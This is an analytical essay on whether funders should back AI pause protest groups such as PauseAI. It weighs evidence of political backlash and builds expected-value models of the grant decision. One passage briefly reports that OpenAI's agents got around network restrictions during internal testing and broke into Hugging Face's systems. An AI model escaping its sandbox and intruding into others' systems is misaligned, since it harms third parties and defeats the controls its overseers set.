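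- Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the centre-right group, hosted the event with PauseAI and thanked Maxime Fournes for "sharing the worries I have."
- Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that political momentum was building towards a moratorium.
- Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who helped to steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, said that lawmakers had to deal with the risk of losing control of AI.
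- Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, said that Europe could still influence how the world governs AI.

Independent reports of the conference are hard to find. PauseAI is unlikely to have invented remarks by sitting politicians, who could easily have complained, but it chose which remarks to publish, so anyone who attended and was unimpressed wouldn't appear in its account.

In its February report, PauseAI quotes Bricmont saying that AI executives had themselves given the "wake-up call" and that politicians should work with them. PauseAI added only months later, in a fundraising appeal, that she had agreed with its position but asked for more public support. The two accounts are compatible, but the second is very convenient for PauseAI, which was asking donors to pay for building that support.

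If Bricmont did say it, she thought the cause had too little visible support, which is nearly the opposite of what funders feared. She may also have been declining politely, since asking campaigners to come back with a bigger crowd would let her do nothing in the meantime. Green parties grew partly out of protest movements, so she is among the politicians least likely to object to a protest. Kolář's attendance is more surprising and probably more informative.

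PauseAI's largest claim is that the conference led Benifei to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so that companies would face conditional limits on development once their models passed certain capability thresholds. Luke Muehlhauser had listed the draft code among the achievements of quiet policy work. If PauseAI is right, a group that was about to demonstrate outside gave one of the insiders' most useful contacts an idea for strengthening the insiders' own policy. But this was a suggestion at a conference, not an amendment, and PauseAI is the only source for what prompted it.

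Insiders also spoke at the event. Stuart Russell gave the keynote, and Risto Uuk, who leads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work, spoke about jobs. Uuk depends on the goodwill of people like Benifei, so he presumably didn't expect to lose it by appearing with PauseAI. However, his employer had given PauseAI money, and an insider who feared the association would have stayed away.

PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Like the letter and the conference, this is evidence about the third claim behind the funders' fear, that officials who connect protesters with insiders will think less of the insiders. That would happen only if the officials disliked the protesters, and at least some politicians in Britain, Germany and Brussels evidently don't dislike PauseAI enough to avoid it. But the funders' argument depends on the officials who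 do dislike PauseAI, and they are the least likely to sign its letters or come to its events.

ControlAI, which doesn't hold protests, provides some more direct evidence. Fortune (2026) described it in July as active in Germany, Canada and the United States, where members of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Britain's new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. ControlAI's access had therefore survived three years of pause protests, including the London march, as well as the petrol bomb at Altman's home, though nobody can tell whether it would have had more access without them.

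### What critics attacked the insiders for

Insider groups and their allies have faced serious attacks in Washington. If protests were hurting these groups, we might expect their opponents to mention the protests, since it would be easy to criticize the groups for their ties to people who chain themselves to doors.

The first major attack came in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It warned that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on an "AI apocalypse," which could crowd out other worries and benefit the AI companies tied to the network. Fortune (2023) summarized the charge as "covertly wielding influence across Washington."

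This was an attack on the insider strategy itself. The fellows were accused of being funded by billionaires, working out of sight, and being too close to OpenAI and Anthropic. PauseAI was then a few months old, and its protests were tiny. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes a series by Bordelon, starting in late 2023, about the influence of AI safety nonprofits and effective altruism.

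In the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter connected the story with Elmore's claim that effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause because it could jeopardize their influence. If she was right, they had given up public campaigning to protect their influence behind the scenes, and were now being criticized for working quietly. Funding a protest group would hardly have prevented that criticism and might have prompted another Politico article, but their caution clearly hurt their reputation too.

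The next target was Anthropic, which many insiders regard as an ally. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the company it is supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

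Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei also rejected the charges and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

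Guido Reichstadter had spent most of the previous month on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office because he thought the company was building AI recklessly. Sacks could have cited him as an example of where fear leads, but his published complaint was about regulation. His term "fear-mongering" still applies to protesters as well as to Anthropic. Someone who thinks talk of catastrophe is a trick will dislike it in both protests and policy papers, and a funder can't avoid that reaction by refusing to fund protests.

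Financial Express (2026) describes Anthropic's later clash with the Pentagon as a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI, so that clash wasn't about protest either.

Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of political action committees, launched in August 2025, two months before Sacks's post. According to Transformer, its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aims to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who aren't. It opposes candidates for their positions on AI policy, whether or not protesters have marched for those positions.

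So the critics attacked money, hidden influence and regulation. All three attacks came before the lockdown at OpenAI, the petrol bomb and the marches of several hundred people, so they don't show that protest is harmless. They are better evidence about what provokes powerful opponents. Insiders were attacked when they seemed to be winning, and a funder could avoid such attacks completely only by funding groups that achieve nothing.

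### The turn towards slowing down in 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew inside AI companies in 2026, which suggests that pause protests had not made the idea disreputable. In July, more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

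Activists could easily claim credit. Stop the AI Race demands that each company agree to pause if the others do, which resembles Amodei's call for coordination. On its website, the group also cites a January 2026 interview in which a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he replied, "I think so." Four months earlier, Michaël Trazzi had gone on hunger strike outside Hassabis's office to ask for something very similar.

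But AI researchers have worried for years about racing each other, and Trazzi used to be one, so he may have chosen a demand he knew company heads could accept. If the hunger strike made a difference, it was most likely by leading the journalist to ask the question, but it is unclear whether the strike prompted it.

The summer's AI incidents are a more likely cause of the change. In July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI later called this a warning about increasingly capable agents. People at AI companies had particular reason to take it seriously because they were building and supervising such systems.

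| 2026 | Protest | AI models and incidents | Companies and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | | | Hassabis gives his "I think so" answer |
| February | More than 300 march in London | | European Parliament members meet PauseAI |
| Spring | Petrol bomb at Altman's home | Anthropic's Mythos model alarms lawmakers | New York finalizes its law on frontier AI |
| June | | | Anthropic says the option to slow or pause would be good for the world |
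| July | About 400 march in San Francisco | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | More than 1,100 employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September | Dozens march in San Francisco | | Amodei's essay; world leaders sign a "Call for Control" |

The timing does little to separate the causes. Trazzi led the San Francisco march on July 11, the same day the attack on Hugging Face began, according to OpenAI's technical report. Both came before the employees' statement, so a before-and-after comparison would credit them equally.

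Some of that evidence comes from the reasons officials and their advisers gave. The Martens Centre, a centre-right European think tank, noted that nobody had told the agents to do what they did, and argued that governments needed systems for AI incidents even when no human meant any harm. It was discussing cooperation between Canada and the European Union, whose leaders, Mark Carney and Ursula von der Leyen, had both signed the "Call for Control" launched at the United Nations. Members of the European Parliament had already reacted to a new model, Mythos, in the spring. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that the centre-right member Pablo Arias Echeverría said Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in American cybersecurity.

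Politicians also learned that they could explain such incidents to voters. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all of the groups. It began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. Engagious didn't randomly assign some participants to hear the story without the break-in, so the tests can't show how much it added. They do suggest that politicians no longer needed to start with a thought experiment when talking about AI risk.

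The incidents can't explain everything, however. By June, a month before the break-in, Anthropic had publicly favoured giving the world a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. The incidents explain state laws even less well. Sacks was already complaining about the states in October 2025, and the legal publisher Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York had finalized its RAISE Act, which covers frontier models.

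Voters wanted stricter rules before the summer as well. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes an early April survey of 2,702 registered American voters, most of whom preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told it might mean giving up the lead to China. State legislators who followed their voters did not need a march or a rogue agent to persuade them to support stricter rules.

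Protest might still have contributed in a way that is almost impossible to measure. PauseAI's theory is that a sudden event opens a brief opportunity that only an existing movement can use. On that account, the break-in and the marches would have worked together, and it would make no sense to ask how much each contributed. But the theory predicts the same events as one in which the break-in alone caused the result. Testing between them would require a similar country or company that had the incident without the protests, and none exists because the incidents were global news.

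Incidents also lead people to protest. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled after the Hugging Face break-in, and Yeni Şafak presents the London march of November 2026 as following the year's incidents. If alarming news both enlarges protests and changes officials' minds, the two effects will coincide even if officials pay no attention to the protests.

The same problem affects the argument that protests did no harm. The protests probably did not badly damage the idea of slowing down, since more than 1,100 employees and the head of Anthropic argued for something close to it within months of the petrol bomb. But these were company figures discussing an idea, not officials deciding whom to meet, and the incidents were strongly increasing interest in AI safety. If the incidents raised officials' interest by ten points while the protests lowered it by two, observers would have seen only a rise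 of eight.

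## How should a funder weigh the risk of backlash?

A funder considering a grant to a protest group has to compare the good it might do with the damage it might cause. Let p be the chance that the grant helps and B the size of the benefit. Let q be the chance that it causes a backlash and H the size of the harm. The grant is worth making if

pB > qH + C

where C is its cost, meaning the good that the same money would do elsewhere. All three amounts need a common unit, such as the change in the risk of an AI catastrophe. One grant can both help and cause a backlash, so p and q don't have to add up to one.

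Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant has a 30% chance of helping and a 10% chance of causing a backlash. Since helping is three times as likely, the grant would be a mistake, setting aside its cost, only if a backlash would do more than three times as much harm as helping would do good.

When estimating both chances, a funder should count only the difference the grant would make. PauseAI held protests before any large funder supported it, so some risk of backlash exists with or without the grant.

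A funder could estimate q by multiplying the chances of the four steps between a protest and an insider group's loss of access. If each step has a 50% chance, q is about 0.06 for one protest, and the harm would have to be nearly five times the benefit to outweigh it. If each step has a 90% chance, q is about 0.66, and a harm less than half the size of the benefit would outweigh it. Ten protests carry less than ten times the risk of one, because the same officials would see many of them and probably react similarly.

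### Which disagreement matters most?

Suppose the benefit would add 100 points, the harm would subtract 100, and the grant costs 10. With the same chances as before, the grant is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 points. The table changes one number at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Number changed | Less favourable | Result | More favourable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of helping | 10% | −10 | 50% | +30 |
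| Chance of backlash | 30% | −10 | 2% | +18 |
| Size of harm | 500 | −30 | 20 | +18 |
| Size of benefit | 30 | −11 | 300 | +70 |

The most important estimates here are how much an AI safety group would lose if officials stopped listening and how much a larger pause movement would achieve, because people can disagree about them by a factor of ten or more. Most of the available research is about whether protest helps or provokes a backlash, and hardly any of it measures either quantity.

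The sizes of the harm and the benefit also depend on how much insider work is worth. Someone who credits insiders with most of the progress on AI policy might put the harm at 500 points and the benefit at 30, which makes the grant worth −51. Someone who thinks governments will reverse that progress without public pressure might choose 20 and 300, which makes the grant worth +78. Both put the chance of backlash at 10%, so more research on that chance might not reduce their disagreement.

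If the grant had only a 5% chance of producing a benefit of 100 points, its expected benefit would be 5 points, which is less than its cost of 10 even with no risk of backlash.

### Who protests if the funder says no?

Refusing money to one group doesn't stop people from protesting, and they may join a less disciplined one. Emma, the bartender who filmed Pull the Plug's disruption of a hotel dinner, joined the group after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's warning. She told the Guardian (reprinted in Formosa Deportiva) that she wanted to show people they didn't have to feel powerless. PauseAI might have given her a lawful way to do that, but there is no sign that she went elsewhere because it lacked money.

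PauseAI uses this argument in its own fundraising. It predicts that if the public isn't organized, people will express their worry about AI in more hostile ways and discredit the whole subject. Mauro Lubrano, the researcher on anti-technology extremism, doesn't depend on PauseAI's donors, and he expects more people to turn to violence if their demands for accountability and democracy in AI governance go unmet. But this could also be a reason not to fund PauseAI, since a bigger PauseAI might raise hopes for a treaty that governments then don't agree to.

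Funding a moderate group could also produce splinter groups. Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and, as Goldman reports, broke with it over tactics. A larger PauseAI would bring together more people who find its rules too cautious. Pull the Plug drew some of its activists from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, so it would probably exist regardless of PauseAI's budget. Two groups are too few to show whether funding PauseAI makes its more radical rivals larger or smaller.

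The funder can still include its guess about backlash in the calculation. Suppose the chance of backlash is 10% with the grant and 6% without it, so the grant adds four percentage points. If the grant has a 30% chance of helping, the harm from a backlash would have to be 7.5 times the benefit to cancel out the grant's expected good. But if refusing the grant would push enough people into more radical groups to raise the chance of backlash without it to 12%, the grant would reduce the risk, and fear of backlash would be a reason to fund it.

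### Lost trust and missed chances

Trust may be harder to replace than money. Public opinion can recover, as it did in Britain on the ban on new oil and gas licences, but an official who has dismissed a think tank may never look at its work again. Similarly, PauseAI thinks it could correct a chapter that drifted from its mission, because it can revoke the chapter's licence to use its name, but it expects a reputation for hating technology to fade only slowly.

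If a mistake would be permanent, a funder has reason to wait and learn more. But a missed opportunity can be permanent too. If a crisis makes governments willing to discuss a treaty, but only for six months, a grant that arrives in the seventh month is too late. The risk of lasting harm is therefore a much better reason to do research quickly than to delay indefinitely.

### PauseAI's sign-ups in 2026

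Such an opportunity can appear suddenly, as it did in the summer of 2026. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose from roughly 50 a week in June to about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in and then to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

At June's rate, PauseAI would have needed about three months to get as many sign-ups as it got that week. The week's total was also close to its entire membership a year earlier, which it put at over 600. PauseAI organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports another September protest outside Downing Street, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK handed out leaflets at a London tube station and found that someone came up to talk every few minutes.

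PauseAI could put some newcomers to work immediately, because its email tool lets a supporter send a personalized message to a politician in under a minute. Building a local group takes longer. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with local people, travels to their city to help them hand out flyers, and then adds the group to a monthly call with the other local groups.

Training takes even longer. About 80 people attended PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February, and *One Year of PauseAI UK* reports that several later met their members of the European Parliament. PauseAI planned two such conferences a year on its minimum budget. If each trained 80 people, PauseAI would need more than four years to train everyone who signed up in that week.

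PauseAI doesn't seem to have published how many of the 681 stayed. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds of people joined the November march, which isn't clearly more than the crowd of over 300 in February.

Emergency grants would have been of limited use by then. Gates points out that moving money and then turning it into results both take time, and that groups used to scarcity may fail to act even when they could achieve a lot. A funder who wants a movement to be ready for a crisis has to pay for organizers during the quiet months, when crowds are small and the grant looks least impressive.

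But the same crisis also made insider work more valuable. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the AI blogger Zvi relays an account by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Soares had arranged to see one member of Congress, and about six came through the room with urgent questions. A funder could have paid for more people to take such meetings, so the value of those extra meetings belongs in C, the cost of funding protest instead.

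### Attaching conditions

The Climate Emergency Fund, which raises money for disruptive climate groups, pays only for legal, nonviolent activities such as recruitment and training, according to its *Apply for a Grant*. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists art supplies and press support, but "not protest itself," and requires groups to account for everything they spend.

These conditions may protect donors from legal trouble, but they do much less to protect a moderate group's reputation. The fund gave seed money to Just Stop Oil, whose activists later blocked roads. If a donor pays for a group's training, the group can spend its other money on a blockade.

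A rule against violence would also be too loose for a funder worried about disruption. Pull The Plug calls itself a non-violent movement, and people can shout at a dinner without hurting anyone. The funder would have to require lawful behaviour, as PauseAI already does. This condition would barely change how PauseAI acts, but it would give the funder a clear reason to withdraw if PauseAI broke its own rule.

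A funder could also require grantees to keep their brand distinct from their allies' at every joint event, with a separate sign-up page and separate demands. Miller explained in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that he had done this when PauseAI UK organized its February march with Pull the Plug.

A funder could also pay for organizing and leave protest to other donors. Michael Dickens, who planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US in late 2025, thought its letter-writing campaigns might be the most important thing it did. Letters from constituents carry little risk of guilt by association, but the group that helps people write them would still be known for its marches.

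A grant can also pay for marshals and for training in handling a member who starts talking about violence. If these precautions cut the chance of backlash from 10% to 5%, they reduce the expected harm by 5 points if a backlash would do 100 points of harm, and by 25 points if it would do 500. A funder that expects a backlash to do more harm should therefore be willing to spend more on these precautions.

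### Using separate donors

The Climate Emergency Fund also gives donors some distance from the groups they pay for. It accepts anonymous gifts and offers a "safe harbor" to people who want to fund disruption. It began in 2019 with $600,000 in pledges, including $500,000 from Aileen Getty, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund*. The fund now gives about $4 million a year, usually in grants of $25,000 to $85,000.

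The fund once supported some non-disruptive groups, but in early 2022 it decided to give only to groups that use disruptive tactics or directly support them. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Climate Activist Ecosystem*, Margaret Klein Salamon, then the fund's executive director, called this "a very specific role in the movement ecosystem." Donors to insider climate groups can leave protest to the fund, so the climate movement gets both kinds of work without any one donor paying for both.

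The Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026) says that a disruptive flank gives insiders bargaining power, but its figures measure publicity. The median disruptive grantee received 135 media hits, compared with 8 for the others. Media hits can include hostile articles, and the fund compared different groups from before and after it changed its policy. *Coco Gauff Won. So Did Climate Change Protestors*, an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, tells philanthropists that research has found little evidence of backlash against nonviolent action. That claim is too strong, because occupations and blockades reduced support for climate policies in the large French experiment.

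Some funders have supported moderate and radical groups at the same time. In 1962 several American foundations, including Taconic and Field, began funding the Voter Education Project, which the Southern Regional Council ran. The project gave money to the NAACP and the Urban League, and also to CORE and SNCC, whose members were known for sit-ins and Freedom Rides. The money was for registering Black voters, which all four groups were willing to do. In AI safety, the Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI and also has its own staff working on policy in Brussels.

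Coefficient Giving funds so many insider groups that it would probably do better to leave the funding of protests to a separate donor. That donor should preferably be public, since journalists may eventually identify an anonymous one, and secrecy would make an ordinary grant look like astroturfing.

### Running trials and surveys

A funder unsure about both p and q could start with small grants. The Climate Emergency Fund's *What We Fund* describes seed funding for new movements and claims that a fairly small sum greatly improves their chances. An AI safety funder testing whether paid organizers raise turnout could also ask insider groups to record whether politicians from the cities in the trial still agree to meet them.

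The funder would learn more from such a trial about the benefits than about a rare harm. If organizing had a 10% chance of causing a backlash in each city, there would still be about a 35% chance of seeing none in ten cities. A local trial would also miss a scandal that changed opinions in Washington or Brussels. Small grants limit what the funder can lose while it learns, but a frightening incident can start in a very small group.

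A survey experiment with politicians would measure their reactions more directly and wouldn't require a protest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grant has a 30% chance of producing 100 points of benefit. Suppose also that a backlash would do 200 points of harm, and that the funder thinks the chance of one is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. If we ignore the grant's cost, the expected benefit is 30 points and the expected harm is 45, so the funder should refuse.

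A perfect study would change that decision half the time. If the true chance turned out to be 5%, the expected harm would be only 10 points, and the funder could make a grant worth 20. The study is therefore worth 10 points on average, a tenth of the full benefit. A real survey would be less accurate and so worth less, but it would also be useful to every other funder with the same worry. The funder could pay for the survey while making a small grant, so the group wouldn't have to wait for the results.

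### Refusing openly

A funder that still decides against the grant can publish its reasons. When the field's largest funder turns down a grant and gives no reason, other donors may assume it found something badly wrong. If it says it supports groups that lobby the same officials and doesn't want to be publicly associated with a march, donors with no such grantees know the objection doesn't apply to them. If it says it expects marches to achieve little, the protest group can respond with evidence.

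A public refusal could cause some of the harm the funder wanted to prevent, because journalists and opponents would quote any statement that PauseAI was a risk to AI safety's reputation. The funder can reduce that danger by describing its own constraints instead of the group's faults. It could also say what would change its mind, such as a survey showing that reading about a lawful march did not make officials less willing to meet a think tank.
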